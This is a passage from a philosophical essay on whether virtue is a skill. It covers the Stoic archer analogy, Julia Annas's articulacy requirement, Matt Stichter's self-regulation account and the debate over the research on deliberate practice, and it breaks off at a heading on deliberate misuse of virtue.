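Carneades, a second-century BC member of Plato's Academy in its sceptical phase, was famous for arguing both sides of any question. On a visit to Rome in 155 BC he defended justice one day and attacked it the next. Cato the Elder, the great-grandfather of Cicero's speaker, was appalled and had him sent back to Athens.

Carneades argued against the Stoics that every craft is concerned with something outside itself. Medicine is concerned with health and navigation with steering ships, so if wisdom is the craft of living, it too must be about something other than itself. Socrates had pressed Critias on the same point. Carneades added that people practise a craft for the sake of this external thing. Nobody would spend years learning archery if no one cared where arrows landed, and it seems just as absurd to stake one's whole happiness on trying to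 get health if health is worth nothing.

The Stoics could not reply that health does not matter at all. Aristo, an early associate of Zeno's, held that view, and Cato objects that wisdom would then have nothing to do, since there would be nothing to choose between. So they had to explain why anyone should pursue health. If the reason is that health makes a life go better, then virtue is not the only good, and "preferred indifferents" are ordinary goods under another name. If the reason has nothing to do with happiness, then a person has two ultimate ends, although the Stoics agreed with the other Greek schools that happiness is the only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* finds this dilemma in both Cicero and Plutarch, a Platonist writing around AD 100. In his dialogue *De communibus notitiis adversus Stoicos*, Plutarch accuses the Stoics more generally of perverting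 the common ideas on which they claim to base their philosophy.

### Replies, ancient and modern

Cato replies that health has value without being good. He borrows a comparison from Zeno, who observed that people at a royal court describe the ministers as "promoted", but never the king, who ranks above them. Health and wealth are like the ministers, and virtue is like the king. This explains how the Stoics used their terms, but not why anyone should go to trouble over things like health and wealth when they add nothing to happiness.

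Some modern scholars look for an answer in the structure of stochastic crafts. Klein reports that Gisela Striker traces the doctors' joke "operation successful, patient deceased" to the gap between a surgeon's performance and its result. The surgeon's claim that the operation succeeded may well be true, which helps the Stoics. But the joke is funny only because the operation was for the patient's sake, so it does not show that operating well would matter if survival did not.

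Brad Inwood also holds that the Stoics thought of virtue as like a stochastic craft, though Klein credits him with noticing how awkward the fit is. On the interpretation Inwood accepts, the Stoics reversed Aristotle's labels, so that hitting the target is the archer's task and shooting well is her end. This puts the end within her control and makes Cato consistent. But as Klein objects, changing the labels doesn't change why archery is worth practising, which is that hitting things is useful.

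Klein thinks the Stoics never made the comparison. He attributes it to Carneades, who wanted to push them towards the view that a happy life needs good fortune as well as virtue. Cicero's archer is unusual because his only goal is to aim well, and Klein takes Cato to be contrasting him with ordinary archers. As evidence, Klein cites Cato's rejection of medicine and navigation, and a letter in which Seneca, a later Stoic, says that a helmsman trying to reach harbour is not a proper comparison for virtue. Klein's reading explains why Cato drops archery so quickly, but it is still a reconstruction. Cato does say that the archer's end corresponds to the chief good, so this unusual archer, at least, must resemble a virtuous person.

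Klein thinks the best model of Stoic virtue, besides dancing, is a game. The skill of getting a golf ball into a hole in one stroke may be worth a good deal, even though having the ball in the hole is worth nothing. The philosopher Thomas Hurka considered this idea of value distinctively modern, but Klein finds it in the Stoic Epictetus. Epictetus compared Socrates at his trial to a man playing ball with good form, where the ball was prison, exile, poison and the prospect of leaving his children orphans. Annas had earlier rejected sport as a model for Stoic virtue, arguing that ancient sport was violent and competitive, but Klein cites several Stoic texts that use it.

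Games do answer the objection that aiming cannot be worthwhile if the target is worthless, but it is less clear that the answer carries over to life. Bernard Suits, on whose work Hurka relies, defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and a fever is not an obstacle set up so that doctors can exercise their skill. In golf, the rules also make getting the ball into the hole the player's goal. If the sick brother's life matters only as the ball does in golf, we still need an explanation of why the man should try to save it.

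John Cooper, Tad Brennan and, in a later article, Klein offer such an explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a promising way out of the dilemma. The Stoics believed that Zeus governs the world by a perfectly rational plan and that living well means living in agreement with it. People cannot foresee the plan, but experience shows what usually happens by nature, and on that evidence pursuing health is usually the best way to follow Zeus. So the man tries to save his brother because this is his best judgement of what the plan requires of him. Health is then neither a part of happiness nor a second ultimate end. The interpretation fits the formula of Diogenes of Babylon, a second-century head of the school, who said that the end is to reason well in selecting things that accord with nature. But it helps only those who believe in the plan, and everyone else still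 has to answer Carneades.

### What the Stoic version gains and costs

The Stoics hold that bad luck cannot spoil virtue, and that a good person is as happy under torture as she was before. It is easy to accept that an honest witness is no less honest when the jury disbelieves her, and Aristotle, who also thought praise should depend on what people can control, could agree. The Stoics also have to say that her life is no worse for the wrongful verdict, which is much harder to believe. Zagzebski, who thinks virtue requires reliable success, would want to know how often such a witness is believed. In the contemporary philosopher Ernest Sosa's version of the archer example, the archer must hit the target.

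The Stoic view also helps the skill thesis, because the Stoics can answer the questions that Socrates' companions could not. The art of living deals with things other than itself, namely health, money, danger and the claims of other people. Its end is to use these well, so it does not have to produce any of them, and the search for a product in the *Euthydemus* is unnecessary.

By contrast, the Stoic view of the craftsman is strange. Cato counts grief and fear as wrong in themselves, so the man who has lost his brother should not grieve. Klein accepts that, on this view, a doctor who desires to cure her patient, rather than merely doing everything she can to cure him, has a false belief about what is good. Terence Irwin has argued that a Stoic could reasonably care about results and be disappointed by them, but Klein thinks this is incompatible with making virtue the only object of rational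 desire.

The Stoics' standard of knowledge also makes it harder to compare becoming good with learning a skill. A pianist can be fairly good and still improve, but the Stoics denied that virtue comes in degrees, because they thought that a person either has unshakeable knowledge or does not. In their view, a woman who has worked at honesty for thirty years does not have the virtue at all if one clever argument could still unsettle her. The Stoics wrote books of practical advice for people who were making progress, but by their own theory none of those readers had yet acquired the art of living.

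## Annas on learning, aspiring and explaining oneself

Julia Annas starts her account of virtue from people who are still learning, whereas the Stoics defined virtue by the sage, who has already perfected it. She thinks we cannot understand what virtue is until we understand how people acquire it. She also keeps Socrates' demand that craftsmen be able to explain what they do, and much of the criticism of her account concerns that demand.

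### What Annas required of a skill in 1995

Stichter sets out three conditions for genuine skill that Annas, in *Virtue as a Skill*, drew from Socrates' demands on a craft. An expert must be able to teach what she knows, understand the principles that unify her field, and "give an account", which means using those principles to explain and justify a particular decision.

Suppose a doctor gives an old man half the usual dose of a drug because she knows his kidneys clear it slowly. This knowledge lets her explain the dose to a student and work out what to do for a young woman with damaged kidneys, whom the rule "halve it for the old" wouldn't cover.

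Philosophers call the ability to explain and justify what one does articulacy. Annas admitted that many skilled people lack it. Someone may learn plumbing by watching someone else, without working out any general principles, and expert gardeners may be unable to state the principles they follow. She replied that Socrates was not interested in skills for their own sake. If some skills don't require articulacy, they are unlike virtue in that respect, and the analogy should rely on skills that do.

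Stichter complains that Annas gives only one example of a skill with the full structure, which is medicine. Ancient doctors did not agree that medicine has it. He also thinks the comparison between virtue and skill becomes less appealing once she admits that not all skills have this structure. The comparison was meant to explain something obscure through something familiar, but the skills most of us know are more like plumbing than medicine.

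Annas accepts this cost because she wants virtue to involve reasons. In *The Morality of Happiness* (1993) she contrasted the skill analogy with versions of virtue ethics that treat virtue as a sensitivity to particular cases, which nobody can put in general terms. Her 1995 article draws a similar contrast with Alasdair MacIntyre, who stresses the traditions in which people learn the virtues and, on her reading, asks less for justification. People can teach reasons to one another and criticise them. Suppose a headteacher lets one pupil resit an exam, refuses another, and can say only that she saw this was right. The second pupil's parents have nothing to dispute, and a new teacher can learn only what she decided. If she explains that the first pupil's father had died that week, the second pupil's parents can reply that their son was in hospital.

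### The need to learn and the drive to aspire

Annas next began a book on virtue ethics but gave it up. In *Précis of Intelligent Virtue*, Annas (2015) explains that she had been defending virtue ethics without first getting clear about virtue. She says she should have noticed sooner, since she often taught the dialogues in which Socrates catches others doing the same. She finished *Intelligent Virtue* instead.

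In it she chooses her skills differently, comparing virtue to those that combine what she calls the need to learn and the drive to aspire. One of her examples, farming, is much closer to gardening than to the medicine of the *Gorgias*.

The need to learn means that nobody sensible starts from scratch. People who want to build houses learn from builders. With virtue we do not even have a choice, as Annas (2016), in *Virtue, Skill and Vice*, points out, because we begin when we are too young to learn critically. Children get their ideas of honesty and courage from parents, other children, books and films, and they copy the people they admire. (Nobody, she remarks, makes films in honour of famous cowards.)

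People learn routines from others too, so the need to learn does not by itself set skills apart from routines. The drive to aspire is the learner's wish to understand the point of what she is learning, to do it in her own way rather than just copy, and to keep getting better at it.

Annas distinguishes skill from routine. Routine produces the same response every time, which is why we can depend on it, while skill produces a response that suits the situation. A man who drives home from work every evening once had to learn the way, but now he does it without thinking and has no wish to do it better. On the evening he meant to stop at the chemist's, he may drive straight home. A pianist may have played a song as often as he has driven his route, and with as little attention to her fingers, but she still waits when the singer takes a breath late, and she plays the song differently in a larger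 hall. Annas thinks virtue is like the pianist's skill in this respect, and quotes Aristotle's remark that courage shows most in sudden alarms, when the brave person has had no time to prepare.

A girl learning to be generous might start by sharing her sweets because her mother tells her to. At twelve she copies her mother, who takes soup to neighbours when they are ill. When the man next door loses his job, the girl takes him soup too, and he is stiff with her for weeks. Her mother explains that the woman across the road had been too weak to cook, but the man could cook for himself, and the soup only made him realise that the whole street knew he had lost his job. The girl had imitated her mother accurately without understanding why her mother took people soup. According to *Acquiring Aristotelian Virtue*, early virtue ethicists relied on direct imitation of the virtuous person, and more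 recent writers have concentrated on understanding what makes that person virtuous.

Years later a colleague loses his job. Instead of taking him something, she mentions that a friend's firm is hiring, and she asks for his help with her accounts so that he is not always on the receiving end. Her mother never did anything like this, but it comes from the same virtue as the soup, and she understands the point of it. Since she still wants to improve, she also notices that she is quicker to help people who thank her.

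She may also come to see that her mother's generosity extended only to people of their own religion. Annas thinks anyone old enough to reflect can ask whether the virtues they learned from their culture really aim at the good or are merely conventional. She grants that few people go far with this. Families and countries give us much more comfort and support than the community of honest or generous people, most of whom we will never meet.

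Nancy Snow (2023) argues that ordinary people can develop virtues without realising it, while pursuing goals such as being a good parent or a good nurse. A father becomes more generous by giving his time to his children, though he is only trying to be a good parent. Annas can probably accept this, since the father is trying to meet a standard even if he would not call it generosity. It is less clear whether he could explain his generosity.

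### Does aspiring require explaining?

Annas thinks that articulacy follows from the need to learn and the drive to aspire. In a passage that David MacIver (2021) quotes in *Revisiting Intelligent Virtue*, she writes that skills of the right kind involve both, "and hence the need to 'give an account'". The learner has to understand what she is doing, do it for herself and improve, and Annas thinks this happens when people give and receive reasons.

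It is doubtful that the drive to aspire requires articulacy. The girl did come to understand generosity through her mother's explanation. But a jazz pianist can grasp the point of leaving a silence, develop her own style and keep improving for forty years, and still tell interviewers only that it felt right. She seems to have the drive to aspire with hardly any articulacy.

John McDowell describes a kind person who resembles her. Stichter quotes him as saying that someone can be kind without having the concept of kindness, as long as he thinks of what he does as "the thing to do". When a shy guest is sitting alone, the kind person goes and sits with her. A more theoretically minded observer may classify some of his acts as kind and others as brave, but the kind person need not.

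This example shows that the demand for an account is ambiguous. It may mean that a person must be able to state general principles, or only that she must be able to say what about the situation called for the act. McDowell's kind man could probably do the second. Asked why he went over to the guest, he might say, "She didn't know anybody." This states no principle and does not mention kindness, but it is a reason, and a child could learn from it. It could also be a bad reason, if the guest had gone to that corner for some peace. If he could not say even this much, we might wonder whether he had noticed that she was lonely or had gone over for some other reason.

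### Adams on the names of the virtues

Robert Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, also doubts that learners need concepts of particular virtues. On his reading, Annas thinks parents teach with rules such as "Be honest", and learners then work out what honesty is. Annas imagines a young person who associates bravery with warriors and is confused to find a friend behaving bravely in hospital with cancer. Adams asks how the word "brave" would even occur to someone who had heard it only in talk about soldiers. A warrior accepts a danger he could run away from, while a cancer patient must deal with one she cannot escape. Adams suspects that learners would benefit more from thinking about how to deal with different kinds of fear and pain than from asking which responses count as bravery.

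He also cites a study of children in grades 5 to 8, which he describes as the largest ever done on the success or failure of moral education. It found very little correlation between a child's honesty in one type of situation and in others. Adams's explanation is that lying, stealing and cheating on a test are bad for different reasons, so a child may need different perceptions and motives to avoid each.

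Annas could reply that children of that age are still learning, and that we should expect a beginner's honesty to be patchy, but this doesn't rule out Adams's explanation. Annas might do better to say that the general concept sometimes helps. With a broader idea of honesty, the man who let his buyer believe in a rival offer might see that his silence was not so different from a lie. Adams could answer that he only needed to see that he was cheating the buyer.

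Adams remembers his own upbringing as different from the one Annas describes. His Calvinist parents talked about moral questions a great deal, and he and his sister joined in by giving and questioning reasons. But the family talked mainly about rights, obligations and good and bad motives, and hardly at all about the virtues. His childhood is only one case, but it suggests that children can learn from reasons without learning to classify them by virtue.

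Adams also has two worries about motivation. He wishes Annas said more about how people come to want to be brave or just, though he admits he has no method to offer himself. The comparison with the piano doesn't help much here, because adults who take up the piano usually want to play it already. His deeper worry is that Annas makes the virtuous person's commitment to goodness a commitment to her own virtue, which seems to leave too little room for caring about other people for their own sake. If the woman helping her colleague was mainly trying to be generous, something has gone wrong. Annas argues in the book that virtue is not focused on the self, but Adams says his objection is not exactly about egoism. The comparison with skill suggests a partial answer, since a pianist asks whether she is improving when she practises but should be thinking about the music during a concert.

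### Experts who cannot say how they know

Stichter goes furthest in arguing against articulacy. He relies on the work of Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who concluded that beginners follow rules, while experts normally see what to do without applying any, and so often cannot say how they knew. Patricia Benner, who applied their model to nursing, interviewed a psychiatric nurse with more than fifteen years' experience. The nurse said that when she tells a doctor a patient is psychotic, she doesn't always know how to justify it, "But I am never wrong." Nurses and doctors respected her clinical judgement. Stichter objects that she would not count as an expert under Annas's conditions.

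Annas does not require experts to reason before they act. In a review of *Intelligent Virtue*, Erica Lucast Stonestreet describes Annas's expert as someone who may act fluently, without conscious deliberation, and explain her decision afterwards. The nurse cannot always give such an explanation. Stichter also cites Bloomfield, who reports psychological research finding that the process experts describe afterwards is very often not the one they used.

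The research counts against Annas only if giving an account means reporting how one reached a decision. A doctor may not know how she reached a diagnosis and still be able to show that the blood test and the rash support it. Annas asks for a justification, which can be good even if the expert thought of it after deciding. The nurse is a harder case because she sometimes lacks a justification.

Stichter thinks we demand reasons in ethics because moral success is hard to measure. A chess master who explains a move only by saying he saw it was right keeps his reputation as long as he wins. In ethics, people disagree about what counts as success and who the experts are, so they ask for reasons. They also need explicit principles when they draft laws. Stichter concludes that articulacy matters for moral discussion but not for knowing how to act well.

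This is plausible, but the chess master also learns from his victories whether his intuitions are any good. The nurse presumably learned to trust her own because she could see how her patients fared. Someone whose sense of fairness is slightly off may never get such feedback, particularly if the people around him share the fault, so asking himself for reasons is one of the few checks he has.

### Routine and skill again

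Will Small agrees with Annas that teachers are important. In *The Transmission of Skill* (2014), he argues that the main contemporary theories of know-how concentrate on the individual's practice and experience, and so treat the expert's teaching as marginal. This criticism seems to apply to the Dreyfus model on which Stichter relies.

But Small rejects Annas's distinction between routine and skill. Annas accepts that a skilled person, like a creature of habit, often acts without first reasoning about what to do, but she says that skill, unlike habit, is intelligent and articulate. Small argues that these two claims conflict. If the pianist waited for the singer without thinking about it, it is unclear how the reason she gives afterwards guided her when she waited. If being able to give a reason later is enough, the commuter's routine is intelligent too, since he can tell us that he turns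 left because it is quicker. Small prefers to explain the intelligence of skill by Aristotle's idea of a rational capacity, which can produce opposite results, as medicine can heal or harm. He concludes that virtue and skill do not share an intellectual structure, because virtue is not a capacity of this kind.

Annas's best defence is probably a remark that Adams quotes approvingly, that a practical ability is "constantly informed by the way the person is thinking". The pianist's understanding of the song shows in how she waits for the singer, since she would have hurried had the singer come in early. The commuter, driving by routine, goes past the chemist's without making the intended stop. This difference in flexibility seems enough to separate skill from routine, and it is close to Ryle's contrast between know-how and habit. But it doesn't depend on articulacy, so a pianist who never explained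 anything would still count as skilled.

### Having a virtue, teaching it and correcting it

MacIver imagines someone who always does the right thing out of natural pleasantness, without thinking about it or striving for it. He doubts that such a person exists, but says that on Annas's account this person would be ethical without being virtuous. He also takes Annas to hold that people with Down's syndrome cannot be virtuous. If the articulacy requirement implies this, that is a serious problem, because some people who could never state a principle are reliably kind to the right people at the right time.

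*Virtue as a Skill* makes articulacy a condition of having a skill, whereas Stichter treats it as a separate accomplishment that is useful in discussion. *Knowing more than we can tell* takes a middle position, using Wittgenstein's remarks on perception to argue that a person can understand conceptually more of what a situation requires than she can put into words. This view fits the jazz pianist and may fit the nurse.

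Being articulate does not seem strictly necessary even for teaching, since old Joe managed to pass on plumbing without explaining anything. But his apprentice cannot easily find out where Joe was wrong. Similarly, if the girl had only ever watched her mother, she would probably have copied the limits of her mother's generosity along with the generosity.

Sympathy, as well as reasons, can reveal such limits. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, who has grown up among slave-owners, helps Jim to escape while believing that this is wicked. Every argument he can put into words favours handing Jim over, and his sympathy is a better guide. But he writes a letter that would betray Jim before tearing it up. Annas could fairly say that sympathy so nearly overridden by argument is not yet a reliable disposition. Huck needed to be able to say, if only to himself, what was wrong with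 the arguments. For someone with his upbringing, that ability may be the difference between a kind impulse and a virtue.

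## What research on expertise says about acquiring virtue

Annas thinks that people learning virtue need a drive to aspire, but people can want to improve without knowing how. Stichter looked to psychology for the method in *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018). The book defends the skill thesis, and its first two chapters explain how people could acquire moral virtues by the same process as other skills. Mark Alfano criticises the book on several points in *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2020), but he says he has seen no other account precise enough to show when practising a virtue is likely to work.

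### Goals within goals

Stichter's basic idea is self-regulation, which means setting a goal, comparing one's conduct with it and correcting the difference. Control theory describes the same process in machines and animals. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a target and switches on the boiler when the room is too cold. It keeps taking readings so that it can switch the boiler off when the room reaches the target.

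People, unlike thermostats, react emotionally to their progress toward a goal. Stichter (2020) takes this point from the psychologist Albert Bandura in *Critical Reflection on a Flourishing Life*, a conference paper that draws on the book. We are usually pleased when we reach a goal and reproach ourselves when we fall short, and both reactions are stronger when we value the goal highly. Self-reproach can also come before we act. A man who is about to lie may feel guilty, which alerts him that he is about to break one of his own standards and gives him a reason not to.

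Many goals are too large or vague to act on directly. Someone who wants to be a good friend needs a more definite aim, such as keeping in touch with Sam while his mother is ill, and then something she can do, such as phoning on Tuesday. A smaller goal can be part of the larger one and not just a means to it. Buying a train ticket is a means to visiting Sam, but phoning him is part of being his friend. Stichter, like many virtue theorists, thinks honesty and courage are likewise parts of living well, not just means to it.

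Small goals also give better feedback. Stichter says that a person deciding whether to tell a friend a hard truth should ask whether doing so would be honest and kind. Asking whether she will judge on her deathbed that she lived well would not help her decide, just as a player choosing her next move would not be helped by wondering whether it will get her into the hall of fame.

### One awkward conversation

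Stichter uses the Rubicon model from psychology, which divides the pursuit of a goal into choosing it, planning, acting and evaluating.

Suppose Ruth notices that she praises whatever her friends show her, and she wants to be more honest with them. Her friend Tom is planning to open a restaurant, and she thinks the rent will ruin him. "Be more honest" doesn't tell her what to do when they have dinner on Thursday, so she chooses the narrower goal of telling him about her worry while there is still time to discuss it.

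Whether Ruth goes through with the conversation depends on whether she believes she can, as well as on how much she values honesty. Bandura argued that people have little incentive to act, or to persevere when things get difficult, unless they believe they can bring about the result they want. He called this belief perceived self-efficacy. If Ruth thinks she always loses her composure when a friend looks hurt, she will probably put the conversation off, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about honesty. She might do better to start by telling a colleague that his slides are too crowded. If that goes well, she will have some evidence that she can handle the harder conversation.

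Next she needs a plan, because if she only intends to be frank, she has to find the right moment on Thursday while dreading it. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, fixes the moment in advance. For example, she could decide that if Tom asks what she thinks, she will mention the rent first. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests of such plans and found a medium-to-large effect on whether people achieved their goals. Few of those goals were moral, but there is no obvious reason why a cue that helps people exercise would not also help them tell the truth.

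On Thursday Tom asks, and Ruth says the restaurant sounds wonderful. She mentions the rent only as she is putting on her coat. When she compares this with her goal, she sees that she raised the subject too late for Tom to ask her anything. She went wrong in her first sentence, because after "wonderful" any criticism would have sounded like taking it back. Noticing this is more useful than resolving to try harder next time, because it shows her what to change, and so she works on her first sentences.

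Evaluating the attempt may also lead Ruth to question the goal. If Tom is hurt, she can ask whether telling him was worth it, which Stichter calls a question about the goal's desirability. Or she can ask whether she could have done it better, perhaps when his family wasn't listening, which is a question about its feasibility. The loop doesn't prevent her from choosing the more comfortable answer and deciding to mind her own business.

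Alfano also finds in the book the idea that what someone ought to do depends partly on what she can reasonably expect to manage. An expert in honesty might have brought up the rent at the table without spoiling the evening, but Ruth might do better to write Tom a letter.

### What becomes automatic

In his handbook chapter, Stichter says that people usually reach an acceptable level of performance and then stop improving, however much experience they gain. To improve further, they need deliberate practice, which means choosing a specific weakness, attempting something they cannot yet do and using feedback to correct their errors. Ruth, for example, could be frank about slides for twenty years and still be no help to a friend who asks about his marriage.

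As Ruth improves, parts of the task stop needing her attention. Experienced drivers can watch the cyclist ahead because they don't have to think about the pedals. Once Ruth no longer struggles with her opening sentence, she may notice that Tom has gone quiet and guess that he has already signed the lease.

According to Stichter, experts mostly carry out their actions without deliberating, but they need to deliberate about some of the situation and most of the strategy. Pacherie and Mylopoulos (2021), in *Beyond automaticity*, argue that the interplay between automatic and deliberate control distinguishes skill from habit and makes skill flexible. They also deny that deliberate control always directs automatic control. These accounts are more complicated than the Dreyfus brothers' model of intuitive expertise, which Alfano calls outdated.

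Woodcock (2021), in *Thinking the Right Way (at the Right Time) about Virtues and Skills*, asks whether a good person should sometimes be unable to call her reasons to mind. Suppose she could spend the price of lunch with a friend on food for a stranger in desperate need. On any given day the stranger's need seems more important, and one missed lunch will not end a friendship. But if she reasons like this every day, she will eventually have no friends. Woodcock suggests that she may be better off if she cannot weigh lunch with her friend against the stranger's need each time.

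It does seem a bad idea to reopen the question before every lunch. But she can keep in mind that missing a whole series of lunches would destroy the friendship, which is also a reason. Woodcock's example therefore supports settling some questions in advance, as an if-then plan does, more than it supports losing sight of why one settled them.

### Does practice make experts?

The best-known evidence for deliberate practice comes from *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993), a study of thirty violin students in West Berlin. Ten were the best at their academy, ten were good, and ten were training to be music teachers. The students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone at each age since they began. By eighteen, the best had averaged a total of about 7,400 hours, the good ones about 5,300 and the future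 teachers about 3,400. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, a critical review from 2020, reports that the most accomplished musicians had reached around 10,000 hours by early adulthood. Ericsson and his colleagues concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in final performance.

This conclusion is stronger than the study's design supports. The researchers did not assign anyone to practise more or less, and children who improve quickly may practise more because they are improving. The students were also relying on memory.

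Later work found a weaker and less consistent relationship between practice and performance. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, combined the results of 88 studies. Practice accounted for about a quarter of the differences in performance in games and about a fifth in music and in sport. In education it accounted for 4 or 5 per cent, and in the professions for 1 per cent at most.

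Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, then repeated the violin study with thirty-nine students. They used a double-blind procedure so that expectations about who should have practised most would not influence the answers. The least accomplished students had practised for about 6,000 hours by the age of twenty, while the good and the best had both practised for about 11,000. In the 1993 study, the best had practised more than the good.

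Defenders of the original theory reply that critics define deliberate practice too broadly. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019) argues that in 1993 the term meant solitary practice in classical music under the direction of a qualified teacher. On that definition, many of the studies that Macnamara and her colleagues combined did not measure deliberate practice. However, Macnamara and Maitra also asked specifically about teacher-designed practice, and it explained no more of the difference between violinists than practising alone did.

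The dispute over what counts as deliberate practice matters for Stichter whichever side is right. His handbook chapter repeats the estimate that expertise takes about 10,000 hours of deliberate practice. He could drop the number, which was only an average for one group of musicians, and still hold that people improve by working on their weaknesses. But if deliberate practice requires a qualified teacher who sets exercises, hardly anyone has ever done deliberate practice in honesty. If it includes any effort to improve, practice seems to matter a good deal in chess but very little in professions such as management, and moral life looks more like management than chess.

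The low figure for the professions may partly reflect how hard it is to measure who is a good manager, which gives Stichter a reason not to treat it as proof that practice fails there. But this helps him little, because moral performance is at least as hard to measure. According to Matuschak, in *Knowledge work rarely involves deliberate practice*, Ericsson thought deliberate practice was impossible in knowledge work, partly because such work has no objective criteria and so gives poor feedback.

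### Training people to reason wisely

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems, since researchers decide who practises what. Grossmann, Dorfman, Oakes and colleagues (2021), in *Training for Wisdom*, ran two such experiments with more than five hundred adults in all. For four weeks, participants kept a diary of their daily experiences, some writing in the first person and others writing about themselves in the third person. Those who used the third person became better at reasoning about conflicts with other people, and were more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge and consider the other person's view.

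This is encouraging for Stichter, because an ordinary person could do the exercise at home without anyone marking the diaries. But the researchers measured how people said they thought about their conflicts, not how they treated the people involved. Ruth could write a balanced account of Thursday's dinner and still say "wonderful" the following week. Other training is closer to conduct. Alfano mentions evidence, which Stichter discusses, that courses in "moral courage" help people stand up to racism and other prejudice.

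### The 2021 symposium

In 2021 the journal *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* published six responses to Stichter's book, along with his replies. Bana Bashour, in *How Did She Get So Good?* (2021), objects that his account makes learning too intellectual. Bashour argues that people sometimes acquire a skill they never set as a goal, as a by-product of learning something else or of doing something that involves no goal at all. Bashour adds that philosophers returned to virtue ethics partly because its rivals over-intellectualised moral behaviour.

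Suppose a ten-year-old girl looks after her small brothers every afternoon and becomes patient without ever having wanted to be. Stichter's theory can explain part of this. She regulated her conduct to meet goals such as getting the boys fed, and she learned that shouting made them slower, but she was not following any standard of patience. Bashour takes Stichter to define virtue as self-regulation by a moral standard. If that reading is right, the girl does not yet have the virtue. This seems acceptable at her age, but it is harder to accept for a woman of fifty whose patience everybody relies on and who has never thought about it. It is also unclear how the theory could explain a boy becoming tactful simply by growing up among tactful people.

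Alfano has a related complaint, that Stichter puts goals first and striving second too strictly, when people often find out what they want by trying for something vague. A woman may start by wanting to be less timid at work and discover that she cares about defending her junior colleagues. Alfano thinks acquiring a virtue is usually like this. In his 2020 paper, Stichter allows that the phases can come in a different order, and that striving for an imprecise goal can make the goal clearer.

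Birondo (2021) reports in the *Introduction* to the symposium that Ellen Fridland suggested supplementing Stichter's use of mental models with action schemas, an idea from research on movement. An action schema is, roughly, a general pattern that a person adjusts to the case, as someone who can throw a tennis ball can also throw a slightly heavier one. Stichter took up the suggestion, and he and Fridland wrote an article that uses it to explain how a virtuous person can act well both reliably and spontaneously.

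Neijzen (2021), in *The Linguistically Informed Virtue-Novice as Precocious*, argues that beginners in virtue have an advantage over other beginners. Most children can use words like "cruel" and "generous", which both describe and judge an act, long before they are reliably kind. A beginner at chess has nothing comparable. This difference does little harm to the skill thesis, since a child who has heard songs all her life also has an advantage when she takes up the violin. It may even help Stichter, because calling a friend's joke cruel tells him both that he did something wrong and roughly what it was.

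### Feedback in moral life

Moral learners don't often get such useful corrections. Alfano points out that people become skilled only in fairly regular conditions, where feedback is quick, clear and accurate. Piloting a barge is harder to learn than driving a car because the results of steering come later. Becoming an expert at picking stocks is practically impossible because the market is too irregular to learn from. Alfano thinks Stichter assumes without much argument that moral life is more like driving, or perhaps piloting a barge, than like picking stocks.

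Ruth's experience suggests that he is right to worry. Tom may be cool towards her for a month and thank her two years later. Or the restaurant may do well because a rival across the road closes, and her warning will look foolish even though it was sensible when she gave it. Tom's wife may be grateful while his brother thinks Ruth is a killjoy.

Feedback can also be prompt and clear but misleading. Alfano's examples include the protest movements led by Martin Luther King, whose members faced police violence. A marcher who took that violence as a sign of a mistake, as a driver takes a scraped bumper, would have learned to stay at home.

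Learners can provide some of the correction themselves. Stichter observes that people often use ordinary skills without a coach present, and so must learn to monitor their own performance. Ruth doesn't need Tom to tell her that she said "wonderful" while thinking the opposite. Her own feedback on that part of honesty is quick and fairly accurate, unless she is deceiving herself. It is much harder for her to judge alone whether she chose the right moment or was kind enough. So feedback is a bigger problem for some parts of a virtue than for others.

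Stichter accepts that self-monitoring has a further limit, since a person can regulate her conduct by any moral standards, good or bad. A boy from a criminal family may feel guilty whenever he is tempted to talk to the police, and over the years he may become very good at keeping silent. He sets goals, compares his conduct with them and corrects it, just as the theory describes. On Stichter's account, evaluating the standards takes practical wisdom, so practice alone cannot make anyone virtuous.

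Some virtues are also difficult to practise on purpose. Ruth can look for chances to be honest, but Alfano points out that a courageous soldier does not want to be in combat. A soldier who looked for battles to practise in would be more likely to acquire a taste for fighting, like the main character in the film *The Hurt Locker*. Alfano considers active-shooter drills in American schools a misconceived attempt at the same kind of practice.

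Alfano's objection is stronger against practising a whole virtue than against practising parts of it. Firefighters rehearse with hoses and ladders without wishing for fires, and this leaves them less to think about in a real fire, though it does not show them how they will behave when frightened. Stichter also distinguishes several kinds of courage, and Alfano grants that this reduces the problem, since people can train to speak up against a racist remark without wanting to hear one.

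If every virtue took years of such work, nobody would have time for all of them. Alfano wonders whether people would have to divide up the virtues, with one person developing courage and another kindness, but doubts this would work. Stichter's handbook chapter offers a different answer, quoting the psychologist Darcia Narvaez, who compares moral judgement to music. Most people learn enough to carry a tune, but reaching the highest level takes concentrated study. Similarly, we expect drivers to be competent, though very few are experts. Stichter suggests that we might expect moral competence of all adults and accept that full virtue is rare.

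Alfano likes this answer but notes that it probably rules out defining right action as what a virtuous person would do, as Rosalind Hursthouse and others have proposed. If competence is enough for most of us, we can act acceptably without acting as an expert would. *The skill model* (2023) raises a different problem for such definitions, arguing that ordinary skills are a good model of practical reasoning only because we assess them by standards that do not depend on the person exercising them. We can judge a doctor's reasoning by whether patients recover, for example, whatever anyone thinks of the doctor. Applying the model to virtue requires a similarly independent test of success. Moral philosophers do not agree on one, and until they do it will be hard to show that thirty years of practice have made somebody more honest rather than just more confident.

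## Whether virtue can be misused on purpose

Practice helps people do a thing well, and it also lets them do it badly on purpose. A good pianist can play a wrong note exactly where she wants one, while a beginner can't control where his wrong notes fall. If virtue is a skill, a good person should be able to do wrong on purpose without being any less good. Hardly anyone believes this. Plato had already seen the problem, and opponents of the skill thesis have often made it their main argument.

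### The best liar and the just thief

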